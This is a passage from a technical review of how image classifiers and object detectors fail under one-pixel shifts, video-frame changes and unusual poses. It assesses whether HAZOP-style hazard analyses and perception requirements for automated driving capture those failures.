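Video frames are more realistic than artificial shifts, but they make it harder to identify why a classifier fails. Between two frames, the object may turn slightly while the focus and compression also change. The human review removed only pairs with obvious changes. Without it, ResNet-152's losses would have been 16.2 and 10.0 points instead of 14.6 and 8.2, so large visible changes explain little of the result, though small ones could still explain a lot.

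Shankar and colleagues examined compression separately. Video files store some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Leaving out the frames that depend only on earlier ones reduced the loss on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 14.6 to 10.2 points. They consider differences of this size modest and conclude that compression is not a major cause. They may be right, since removing frames also leaves fewer chances to find a bad one, but the test can't separate this effect from that of compression.

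Gu and colleagues' results link robustness on video to the one-pixel experiments. Across their 24 networks, robustness to neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to small translations, compared with 0.50 for blur. This doesn't establish that movement causes most of the failures on video, because the correlation with robustness to changes in colour saturation was 0.96, and colours hardly change within a third of a second. The networks that started from ImageNet weights were better at nearly everything, which would produce high correlations whatever the cause of the failures.

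### Missed objects, changed labels and moved boxes

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence, and a program usually discards boxes below some confidence threshold. A small shift in the image can therefore make the detector miss an object, mislabel it, or put its box in the wrong place. Researchers usually combine all three errors in one score, average precision, which is higher when the detector finds more objects and ranks correct boxes above false ones. A box counts as correct if it has the right category and overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5.

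In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, on a black canvas in four positions no more than one pixel apart in each direction. They then ran two searches, one for the position of each photograph that lowered the overall score most and one for the position that raised it most.

| Detector | Average precision, unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions |
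|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The gap between the worst and best scores is about as large as the differences between the detectors, so the choice of a one-pixel shift can reverse their ranking. For RetinaNet on 100 photographs, shifts of up to 15 pixels widened the range to 53.6–75.1, with the unshifted score of 64.2 close to the midpoint. An ordinary shift therefore hardly changes a detector's average score, as with classifiers.

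In one of Manfredi and Wang's examples, the detector labels the same animal an elephant in one position and a cow in the other. They don't count how often the label changes or how often the detector loses an object. Shankar and colleagues partly separate these errors by also scoring the boxes without regard to category. On the worst nearby video frame, a Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 62.8 to 48.8 when categories counted, and from 76.6 to 64.2 when they didn't. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from missed objects and badly placed boxes, although the box-only score doesn't separate those two.

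Blurring before subsampling, Zhang's remedy for classifiers, reduced the gap between Faster R-CNN's worst and best scores from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Manfredi and Wang report a similar gain for RetinaNet, but they give its gap as 3.4, while the worst and best scores listed beside that figure differ by 7.2 points. Running the detector on all four positions and merging the boxes raised CenterNet's score by 2.2 points but took four times as long. Among newer designs, Michaeli and Soudry found that their alias-free transformer was also the steadiest under shifts of a sixth of a pixel, but they tested it only as a classifier.

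### Objects that vanish for one frame

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, looked for video frames in which a detector's confidence in an object suddenly dropped but was high just before and after. They ran two detectors on 73 videos and found such drops in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. About 60 to 70% of the drops had an apparent cause, such as motion blur, something passing in front of the object, or a cluttered background. They saw no such cause for another 20 to 30% and traced those drops to the detector itself.

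Both detectors start from a fixed grid of default boxes, called anchors (unrelated to the anchor frames above), and adjust whichever fits an object best. During training, a default box counts as a match if its overlap with the object is at least 0.5, and as background if the overlap is even slightly less. As an object moves from one default box towards the next, it passes a point where neither box fits well and the detector gives both low scores. Hosoya and colleagues confirmed this by shifting a single picture sideways three pixels at a time and watching the confidence fall and recover. Replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one prevented most of the resulting misses.

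These percentages are useful to a hazard analyst because most momentary misses involved a physical deviation, but a substantial minority did not. However, the percentages come from two old detectors, and the misses without a physical deviation would look different in a detector without default boxes. Removing default boxes is not enough to solve the problem, since CenterNet has none and was the most sensitive of the three detectors in the one-pixel test.

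Current systems still have this problem. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes objects that flicker in and out of the output, although consecutive frames look nearly identical, because their confidence scores keep crossing the detection threshold. *PTC-IoU* (2026) uses such changes to estimate a detector's quality without labels. It pairs boxes of the same category in adjacent frames and divides the confidence they share by the total confidence in both frames, counting the shared part once. It separately measures how steady the boxes' positions are. A detector that makes the same mistake in every frame would still score well.

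### What a tracker can repair

Most systems that work on video pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, a program that predicts where each known object will appear next and matches the new boxes to its predictions. If a box is missing for a moment, the tracker can continue tracking the object. *Albireo* (2026) does this for at most two consecutive frames, and only for objects that the detector recently reported with high confidence. *COVTrack++* instead recovers boxes below the threshold that match an object it is already tracking, so it still relies on evidence from the current frame.

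The same idea sharply reduces false alarms in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), where a detection counts as an event only after it has persisted over several frames. However, this adds a delay. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly three metres.

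Combining frames doesn't always improve detection. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) tested several ways of combining frames to detect insects, and none beat the single-frame detector, although that detector had trained on the test pictures and left few errors to correct. A tracker also can't follow an object that the detector has never reported, and boxes that are repeatedly in the wrong place can cause tracking errors. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that miscalculates an oncoming vehicle's speed for this reason and turns left in front of it. A change in an object's label is dangerous if the software also discards the object's past positions, as a test car's software did before the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

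### A majority vote over three frames

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of frames, and a program accepts the label that at least two of three frames agree on. If the errors are independent, and two wrong frames always spoil the vote, it fails with probability

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

or about 0.7%. If the errors fully coincide, so that the three frames are always right or wrong together, the vote fails 5% of the time and achieves nothing. If they coincide for half of the objects and are independent for the rest, the figure is 2.9%.

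The vote can also fail to help when no frame influences another. Suppose one object in ten is so unusual that the classifier gets a random half of its frames wrong, and the classifier makes no errors on the other nine. The average error is again 5%. A majority vote over three frames of an unusual object is also wrong half the time, so voting leaves the error at 5%. The least typical photographs that Azulay and Weiss tested may behave this way.

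### How often errors coincide

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured how much majority voting reduces errors in classifying German traffic signs, using ten successive pictures of each sign as a car approached. The network mislabelled 7.89% of single pictures. A majority vote over all the pictures so far was wrong 5.57% of the time on average, and 3.69% of the time by the tenth picture. If errors were independent and occurred at the average rate, a ten-picture vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Part of the drop to 3.69% is due to the sign appearing larger in the later pictures.

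Groß and colleagues explain that conditions that change slowly or not at all cause the same mistake repeatedly. Their test partly guarantees this, because they added artificial rain, haze or dirt and kept most of it constant throughout each series. Real dirt also stays on a lens, but the figures are probably more informative about bad conditions than about a clean camera on a clear day.

The two video studies allow a rough check of whether errors cluster, without artificial weather. If a network had an independent 3% chance of failing on each of 20 neighbouring frames, it would fail on at least one of them in 46% of clips. Even a 1% chance would give 18%. On YTBB-Robust, whose anchors come from the collection Gu and colleagues used, ResNet-152's accuracy fell by 8.2 points from 92.9%, a relative drop of about 9%. The networks and the checks differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but it also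 suggests that errors cluster in a few difficult clips.

Adding a second network only partly solves the problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) finds that networks doing the same task can make correlated errors even when their designs and training data are separate.

A report by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean distinguishes isolated glitches, which changing one pixel might be enough to correct, from errors in regions where the network had little training data or the task is harder. An isolated glitch on one frame is a poor predictor of an error on the next, whereas errors of the second kind come in runs. Voting across frames should therefore help most with one-pixel flips on familiar objects and least with the overturned chairs in ObjectNet. This is plausible, but none of these studies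 measures the two kinds of error separately on the same video.

Wrongly assuming that a detector's misses are independent can also make a tracker worse. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that a laser-based detector missed for three steps in a row. Before the misses, the tracker gave the car a 99.9% probability of existing. Assuming that each miss had an independent probability of 5% would reduce the car's probability of existing to 11%, and the tracker would nearly drop a car that was still there. When they allowed for misses that persist, the probability stayed at 87.5%.

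The length of a detection gap matters more to the vehicle than the number of missed frames. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided more collisions as detection became more frequent, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The duration of the gaps had a much stronger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a case in which a tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the probability of missing nine particular frames in a row would be about two in a trillion. A gap that long almost certainly has a single lasting cause, such as fog or a kind of vehicle that the detector has rarely seen.

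## Which of these failures a guideword hazard analysis finds

Fog and an unfamiliar kind of vehicle can both make a detector miss an object for many frames in a row, but a safety team is far more likely to think of the fog. HAZOP's guidewords are meant to help teams think of the less obvious causes too, and two research groups have adapted them to cameras. One group follows the light from its source to the software and looks for places where information gets lost. The other starts from the output, the car's description of the road, and considers how it could be wrong. The two methods differ most on failures that occur when nothing notable has changed in front of the camera.

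### From the light source to the algorithm

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) carried out the first extensive HAZOP of computer vision. They wanted to list everything that makes an image difficult for a program, so that anyone could check whether a test set includes it. They modelled a generic system so the list would not be tied to one product. In this model, light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air or fog, and bounces off one or more objects before reaching the observer, which consists of the camera's optics, sensor and any pre-processing. The observer turns the light into digital data, from which an algorithm extracts information. Information can be lost or distorted at every step.

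The parts that the team studies, which in a refinery would be pipes and vessels, are here seven "locations":

- light sources
- the medium
- a single object
- several objects together, which can hide, shade or mirror one another
- the camera's optics and mechanics
- the camera's electronics
- the algorithm

Zendel and colleagues describe these locations with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, particles, and wave properties such as polarisation. They added ten guidewords for space and time, including "where else", "close or remote" and "faster or slower", to the seven basic ones. The 17 guidewords and 52 parameters give 884 combinations. For each combination, the researchers wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and which hazards could result. At least three of them worked through each location and compared their results, and the analysis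 took a year. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none, and the final list has 947 entries.

For example, combining the guideword "no" with an object's texture suggests a smooth, uniform surface, on which a program that matches points between two pictures finds nothing to match. Combining "where else" with the camera's aperture suggests reflections between the lenses that project the aperture's outline into the picture, where a program may mistake it for an object. Few people would think of the second hazard without the guideword.

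The published list, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, reads like a working document. Many cells just refer to another row, and a few contain only the word "MISSING". The list has grown since 2015, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that it has more than 1,000 entries.

### What counts as lost information

Zendel and colleagues define a hazard as any circumstance or relation that causes a loss of information, and assign it to the location where the loss first occurs. If a strong lamp overexposes part of a picture, they assign the hazard to the light source, even though the error only becomes visible in the algorithm's output.

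Zendel and colleagues use "information" to mean data to which someone has assigned a meaning, so the loss that matters is the loss of something the task requires. The strict mathematical sense would not work here, because even a perfect classifier discards nearly all of its input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits to store, while a choice among 1,000 categories takes about ten. The model Zendel and colleagues use also allows for losses inside the algorithm, such as rounding errors.

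This definition is broader than a purely physical one. If a one-pixel shift changes a correct label to a wrong one, the picture still contains the information the task requires but the network has lost it, so this is a hazard at the algorithm location. Such hazards are harder to find in advance than physical ones, because an engineer can see that fog has removed detail without running a classifier, but usually has to run the network to tell that it has lost information.

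Zendel and colleagues found a meaning for each pairing of an algorithm parameter with one of the seven basic guidewords. But they wrote their list for computer vision in general, so a team that applies it still has to work out how the strides or patches of its own network could lose information.

### A trial on stereo matching

Zendel and colleagues tested the list on stereo matching, in which a program compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and works out distances from how far each point has moved between them. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged that 289 were relevant, 552 did not apply, and 106 could not be assessed from pictures alone. They then searched for the relevant hazards in three public test collections. Two collections of indoor scenes, both called Middlebury, contained 34 and 57 of them. KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, contained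 76, or about a quarter. Most of these hazards involved overexposure, underexposure, surfaces with little texture, or objects hiding one another.

The experts outlined the affected regions. The researchers then ran six stereo programs on the pictures and counted a pixel as wrong if its estimated displacement was off by more than two pixels. For all six programs and all three collections, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than in the pictures as a whole. It was 5% higher in the mildest case, more than twice as high in the worst, and about 1.6 times as high on average. Boxes of the same size placed at random had roughly the same error rate as whole pictures, so the small size of the regions does not explain the difference. The KITTI results are less reliable because the correct distance was missing for more than half of the pixels, and for an even larger share of those inside the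 outlines.

The trial is good evidence that experts with the list can point to difficult regions, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete. To test completeness, the researchers would have had to start from the programs' errors and check how many of them an entry explains. They also didn't test an image classifier, so the trial can't show whether the list predicts wrong labels.

The trial also ignored anything that depends on earlier frames, which kept it simple but ruled out an important kind of failure. When a one-pixel shift changes a label, neither image needs to look unusual. The failure appears only when someone compares the two labels, so a team that checks a test set for hazards one image at a time will never find it.

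Zendel later used the list to build WildDash, a collection of difficult road scenes, and used a classifier to preselect frames containing the listed hazards. Preselection makes it easier to collect pictures of known hazards, but it can't add a hazard that nobody has named.

### Guidewords for the car's description of the road

Molloy and McDermid apply the guidewords to the "world model", the description of the surroundings that a car's perception software passes to the software that decides how to drive. The deciding software has no other source to check the world model against, so even a correct driving rule can steer the car into an object that the world model omits. Molloy and McDermid call a world model that differs significantly from reality a hazardous internal system state. They include "significantly" because every world model lags slightly behind events and has limited resolution.

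Most of the guidewords take on a new meaning as a result:

| Guideword | Meaning for the world model |
|---|---|
| No, part of | the system misses something relevant |
| Less | it misses several relevant things |
| As well as | it reports something that is not there |
| More | it reports several things that are not there |
| Other than | it assigns the wrong category |
| Reverse | a value has the wrong sign, so that a pedestrian seems to walk away instead of towards the car |
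| Early, late | it identifies an object earlier or later than safe driving requires |
| Intermittent | an object comes and goes between pictures, or its category changes |

They added the guideword "intermittent" themselves. They concede it could count as a special case of "no", but they want the team to consider it explicitly. They left out "before" and "after" because they care about what the description contains, not the order in which the system found it. One of their examples of "other than" is a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

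They illustrate two of the guidewords with the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg. By their account, the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which they classify as "late". In the preceding seconds it had repeatedly changed the category it assigned to her, which is "intermittent". Each time the category changed, the software discarded her past positions, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, although she was crossing the road.

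An analyst therefore has to know how the rest of the system uses a label before judging whether an unstable label is dangerous. The case is strong evidence that unstable labels can contribute to a death. Molloy and McDermid don't trace what made the category change, so the case provides no evidence that one-pixel shifts make labels unstable on the road.

Their longest worked example is a system that keeps a car in its lane. For lane-marking recognition, the guideword "intermittent" leads to a row in which the car follows its lane only some of the time, drives erratically and may hit something. The listed causes are a faulty camera, camera data outside the valid range, conditions that obscure the markings, and "incorrect interpretation of camera data". This last cause appears in all five rows on lane markings. It covers predictions that change when the image shifts by one pixel, errors on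 unusual poses, and every other mistake a network can make with a good picture. The analysis shows the team that it needs a safeguard, such as a second type of sensor, but doesn't identify which pictures to test.

Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch such problems without the method, and they answer that current vehicles have reached the road with these malfunctions. That is a fair reason to use the method, but it doesn't show that a team using it would have found the malfunctions. When Molloy and McDermid wrote the paper, they were only beginning to try the method on a small delivery robot.

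### The physical size of a one-pixel shift

Whether a one-pixel shift is a physical deviation depends partly on how far the camera has to turn to produce it. For an ordinary lens with a horizontal field of view θ and a picture *w* pixels wide, the focal length in pixels is

$$f = \frac{w}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

One pixel near the centre covers an angle of 1/*f* radians, and at a distance *d* it spans a width of *d*/*f*.

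| Picture width | Focal length in pixels | Angle per pixel | Width per pixel at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels, from the camera | 1,663 | 0.034° | 3 cm |
| 224 pixels, after reduction | 194 | 0.30° | 26 cm |

These figures are for a 60-degree view. Pixels near the edge cover a smaller angle, so pixels in the reduced picture cover closer to a quarter of a degree on average. One pixel of the reduced picture corresponds to 8.6 camera pixels, so turning the camera by one camera pixel shifts the network's input by only about an eighth of a pixel. A guarantee that covers only whole-pixel shifts doesn't apply to such a shift.

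Ordinary driving produces much larger movements. Molloy and McDermid cite a United Nations regulation that limits the sideways acceleration of automatically steered cars to 3 metres per second squared in normal operation. A car's turning rate is its sideways acceleration divided by its speed. At 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, the regulation therefore allows

$$\frac{3}{13.9} \approx 0.22 \text{ radians per second} \approx 12^\circ \text{ per second}$$

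At 30 frames a second, the camera turns about 0.4 degrees between frames, which shifts the image by 12 camera pixels, or 1.4 pixels at the network's input.

Small changes in size are just as common. At the same speed, the car travels 46 centimetres between frames, so a stationary object 50 metres ahead grows by about 0.9% in the picture. Azulay and Weiss tested nearly the same change when they enlarged photographs from 100 to 101 pixels.

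Many driving systems use network inputs larger than 224 pixels. Each pixel then covers a smaller angle, so an even smaller turn shifts the image by one pixel.

### Four failures in both methods

Neither the stereo trial nor the lane-keeping example includes the failures from the earlier sections. The table applies the two sets of guidewords to four of those failures. Its answers are judgements about what a competent analyst would write, not experimental results.

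| Failure | Which parameter deviates | Whether information is lost | Entry from following the light | Entry from the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shift | camera angle, but within its normal range | only a strip at the edge, until the network subsamples | yes for a wrong position; for a wrong label, only if the analyst knows about subsampling | yes, "intermittent" |
| Slight rescaling | distance, object size or field of view, within the normal range | hardly any when enlarging, some fine detail when shrinking | yes for a large change, unlikely for 1% | yes, "intermittent" |
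| Overturned chair from ObjectNet | orientation of the object | usually none in the picture, though some views hide the shape | yes, "more" or "reverse" | yes, "other than" |
| New ImageNet-V2 picture | none that applies to the set as a whole | little, since trained people can still name the object | unlikely, except for specific suspicions | yes, "other than" |

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has a row for a shifted image, which combines the guideword "where else" with the point spread function, a description of how a lens spreads a point of light over the sensor. The row lists the risk that every location in the picture is displaced. That risk matters for a program that measures positions, but the row does not mention a changed label.

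Combining "no" with the same parameter gives a more useful row, which describes a camera with no optical blur before the sensor samples the light. The consequences are aliasing, jagged edges and false patterns on striped clothing or brick walls, and the same point can look unpredictably different in consecutive frames. Zhang corrected this fault inside networks by blurring before each subsampling step. A team that applied the row to every stride of its network could have found a main cause of shift sensitivity by reasoning alone. But the row is listed under optics, so an analyst has to recognise that a network samples the picture again after the camera does.

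For rescaling, the checklist has rows for objects that are closer, farther away, larger or smaller than expected, and some of them list confusion with another object as the risk. An analyst would probably have a large change in mind. In a refinery, a 1% drop in flow rarely does more harm than a 20% drop, so a team that has examined a large deviation can usually disregard a small one. The team can't assume this for a classifier, since Engstrom and colleagues found pictures that a network got wrong at one angle and right at a larger one.

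The checklist clearly includes the kind of failure seen with the overturned chair. One row describes a program failing to recognise an object because its orientation is more unusual than expected. Other rows describe an object out of place in its surroundings and a camera in an unexpected position. Together, these rows cover the orientation, room and camera angle that Barbu and colleagues varied for ObjectNet, four years after Zendel and colleagues presented the method.

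However, "expected" here means what the network usually saw in training, whereas in a refinery it would mean the design intent. A household robot should recognise an overturned chair, and a car should recognise a person lying in the road, so both cases are within the design intent and differ only from the usual training data. Some rows make this explicit. In one, a light source in a new position lowers the detection rate of an algorithm trained on older scenes. In another, a coloured medium causes failures because the training pictures had unfiltered light.

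If a departure from the training data counts as a deviation, a new ImageNet-V2 picture might be one, but the analyst still needs a parameter to apply the guidewords to. The checklist has rows for object size, orientation and colour, which match the untested suspicions of Recht and colleagues, so an analyst who shared them could write three entries. An entry stating that new pictures may differ from the training pictures in some unknown way would be true, but it would give the team nothing to measure.

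The world-model analysis produces a row for all four failures because it starts from a wrong output, whatever its cause. This helps a safety case, since the car needs protection from a misread chair even if no one understands why it was misread. But the four failures fall into only two kinds of row, and neither kind leads to the remedies that would prevent them, such as blurring before each stride or training on more poses.

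### Whether physical definitions miss these failures

The case against defining perception hazards physically has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A perception hazard is a physical deviation.
2. A team finds hazards by listing such deviations in advance.
3. Some wrong outputs occur while every physical property is within its intended range.
4. The team therefore has no entry for those outputs.

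The argument applies only to teams that restrict their list to physical properties, as the first premise assumes. Teams can avoid that restriction. Zendel and colleagues include losses inside the algorithm, and the IEC's definition of a hazard does not require a deviation. The second premise fairly describes how a HAZOP works, although most teams would also add hazards they know from testing or accidents. Most of the dispute concerns the third premise.

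Defenders of a physical definition can reply that the definition is sound and the analysts' lists were too short, because these failures have physical or engineering causes that a careful team would list. Camera motion is physical, and a gyroscope can measure it. Resampling is an engineering step with settings that someone chose, such as the output size, the interpolation method and the amount of blur. ObjectNet's factors fit the guidewords almost perfectly. Azulay and Weiss found even one-pixel flips mostly in pictures unlike the training pictures, for instance those with a small object, so the shift may only trigger a failure that the object's size has already made likely.

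This reply succeeds for the overturned chair, at least if "intended range" can mean the range covered in training. It also works well for resampling. A team can specify the interpolation method, apply "other than" to it, and then ask what happens if a software update replaces the method. The team can also apply "no" to the blur. These entries are useful and have obvious tests, and a team that lists only weather, light and dirt will miss them.

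The reply is much weaker for camera motion, because one-pixel movements are still within the normal range even when camera motion is on the list of parameters. The refinery's low-flow alarm is useful because the flow is normally high enough. An alarm for one-pixel movements would sound in almost every frame of an ordinary bend, and most of those frames would be classified correctly. Treating the small object as the deviation helps only partly, because one-pixel shifts also change the labels of some well-framed pictures. A team that examines one deviation at a time may also record the small object and the camera motion in separate rows and never consider them together.

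A more basic limitation, identified by Molloy and McDermid, is that methods that look for failures do not directly examine whether a system is safe when it does exactly what its designers intended. A stride that keeps every second value is working as designed even when keeping those values rather than the others changes the label. This can happen without any component breaking or any property of the scene or camera leaving its range.

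The third premise therefore holds for small camera movements and probably for many of the new ImageNet-V2 pictures, but not for unusual poses or badly chosen resampling. The teams it affects can still use guidewords if they apply them to the network's processing steps and look for causes of the instability recorded in the world-model analysis. For a one-pixel shift, the location would be the algorithm, the parameter the blur before a stride, and the guideword "no". The consequence would be values that depend on how the object lines up with the sampling grid, and the hazard would be a label that changes between frames. The team could test for this hazard by classifying each picture at several offsets and, as a safeguard, require the tracker to keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

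## Ways to define a perception hazard that include these failures

A team can classify its test pictures at several offsets without changing its definition of a hazard. It can also broaden the definition, so that a wrong or unstable label counts as a hazard even when every physical property is within range. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed definitions based on the network's design, its output, human eyesight or a list of named changes. Most of these can cover a one-pixel shift, but the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 are harder to cover.

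### Testing stability separately

The easiest option is to keep fog, glare and dirt in the hazard log and put the network's stability in the test plan. In a draft standard on statistical tests for neural networks, ISO (2025) defines stability as the ability to give the same output under specified perturbations of the input. A one-pixel shift counts if it is among the specified perturbations. If a picture may move by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically, it has nine possible whole-pixel positions, so testing 10,000 pictures in all of them takes 90,000 runs of the network.

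ISO also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations. These could include a small object together with a small camera movement.

However, a stability score has no obvious pass mark. Under a random one-pixel shift, DINOv2's label changes for 2.4% of pictures. The hazard analysts would have to judge whether that is acceptable, based on what the vehicle does when a label changes. If their log has no entry for unstable labels, they may never see the score. The test also can't cover ImageNet-V2, because its pictures are new photographs rather than perturbed copies of old ones. The team would need a separate accuracy test on newly collected pictures.

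### Adding parameters for the data and the network

A HAZOP team can instead apply its guidewords to more parameters, such as the resizing method, the crop margin, the position of the sampling grid and the distance from the training pictures. Qi, Conmy and colleagues extend the method in this direction in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). They analyse a system at three levels: the whole machine, the process of building the network, and the network's internal layers. Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. They divide it into 11 parts, including labelling, data preprocessing and feature extraction.

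Some of the usual guidewords take on new meanings. For example, "less" refers to a smaller amount of data. Qi and colleagues add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable", where "incapable" refers to data that nobody can label.

One of their entries comes close to identifying the cause of shift sensitivity. It applies the guideword "wrong" to feature extraction and lists a loss of image information, caused by an unsuitable setting in a pooling layer. Its suggested remedies are to check whether the network needs that layer and to choose a suitable type of pooling. A team could write this entry without having seen a label change. But the entry doesn't mention shifts or changing labels, so someone who knows about aliasing still has to connect it to them.

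This approach takes specialists' time, and a team has to repeat part of the work whenever the network's design changes. Qi and colleagues concede that experts may choose different guidewords for the same cause, so the results also depend on who does the analysis. A more serious weakness is that they let a team skip the network's layers once it has found and mitigated all hazards at the levels above, where they assume problems are easier to fix. A team that considers "misclassification" solved by a second sensor would therefore never examine the pooling layer.

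For ImageNet-V2, the most promising of the added parameters is distance from the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss's typicality score is one way to measure it, but they used it to predict one-pixel flips, not errors on newly collected pictures. Such a score can also show that a picture is unusual without showing why. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that any system in an open environment needs a careful definition of its inputs, but that showing a dataset covers those inputs is a problem specific to AI. A car maker can describe the streets where its cars will drive, but showing that the training pictures represent those streets well enough is much harder.

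### Defining the hazard by the output

Molloy and McDermid treat a significantly wrong description of the road as hazardous, whatever caused it. They also list three sources of uncertainty in a trained model: how well the model fits its task, the quality of the input data, and whether someone is using the model outside its intended scope. Fog reduces data quality, and driving in a country with unfamiliar road signs may exceed the scope. If a classifier changes its answer when a clear picture shifts by one pixel, the problem is model fit, because the input is good and within scope. The same is true of many errors on ImageNet-V2.

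*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to turn this approach into requirements, using the example of a network that finds stop signs. The example follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From this they derive the acceptable probability of missing any one sign, then use the frame rate and braking distance to set a requirement for single frames. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

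This requirement applies to wrong labels regardless of whether they result from fog, a one-pixel shift or an unfamiliar kind of sign. However, a percentage of frames doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated on a few signs. If 20 signs are each visible for the same number of frames, a network that always detects 19 of them and never detects the other meets the 95% requirement exactly. The calculation that begins with missed signs per 1,000 miles therefore has to account for repeated errors on the same sign.

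Limiting the percentage of frames the network gets wrong also doesn't limit how often the label changes. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames at 30 frames a second. The limit allows the network to fail on about nine of them. Nine misses in a row make the sign disappear for 0.3 seconds, while nine separate misses make it disappear and return nine times. Separate misses are worse for software that discards an object's history each time its label changes, as the test car's software did in Tempe. A team worried about one-pixel shifts changing the label should therefore also limit the number of changes per object.

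Like the rows of the world-model analysis, such requirements leave the cause of a failure, and therefore the remedy, open.

### Requiring what people can do

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the requirement on human performance. If a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. An experiment, rather than an engineer's guess, then sets the permitted range of each change.

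To compare different kinds of change, they use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original picture's visible information survives. They define the visual change *v* as 1 − VIF, so 0 means no loss and 1 means complete loss. *v* is also 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture.

About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The pictures had undergone eight kinds of change, such as frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. For each kind, Hu and colleagues estimated the visual change *t* at which people's accuracy began to fall significantly. It was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and only 0.48 for random colour changes. The network then has to satisfy

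$$\text{accuracy on changed pictures with } v \le t \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on the originals}$$

A separate requirement concerns the classifier's predictions rather than its accuracy, so it needs no correct labels. Its thresholds are based on where people begin to change their own answers.

None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the evidence against some of them is weak. To pass the accuracy requirement, a network's estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors had to be zero or less. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass with that standard error, it would have had to be a full point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because its accuracy on clean ones was already within half a point of 100%. The evidence against some CIFAR-10 networks is stronger.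 The accuracy of one fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

A one-pixel shift fits the principle, since people can't see it, but it doesn't fit the method. Hu and colleagues used the CV-HAZOP list to help choose their eight changes, none of which is a shift. They first removed the list's entries on the algorithm because these describe changes to the program, not the picture. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of corruption. They state that VIF limits them to pixel-level corruption and that geometric changes need another measure. They found that no network matched people in both accuracy and consistency over the whole range of visual change.

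Replacing VIF would not be enough, because the requirement on predictions uses an unsuitable baseline. It compares how often a network keeps its label under all tolerated changes with how often it does so under the smallest ones. If the changes were whole-pixel shifts, the smallest would be one pixel, so label changes at one pixel would lower the pass mark instead of counting against the network. Comparing each prediction with the one for the unshifted image would avoid this.

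For ImageNet-V2, *v* is undefined because the new pictures have no originals. A team can still apply the principle to whole test sets by requiring that a network lose no more accuracy than trained people do. Every model that Shankar and colleagues tested would have failed this requirement. However, the people in that comparison had trained for weeks. Hu and colleagues also note that human results apply only to the task, type of picture and kind of change tested.

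A human standard also leaves out failures that people share. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is in danger even if no driver could have seen them, so the human standard can only be a minimum.

### Requiring robustness to named changes

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, leave out the human experiment and test robustness to changes that matter in a particular setting. Their examples are haze, contrast and blur. For haze, they mix every pixel value *x* with a fixed haze colour *C*:

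$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\, C$$

The amount of haze, ε, ranges from 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, to 1, which leaves only the haze colour. For each picture, a program uses binary search to look for the smallest ε at which the network gives the wrong label. An engineer can then plot accuracy against ε and look at the pictures on which the network fails.

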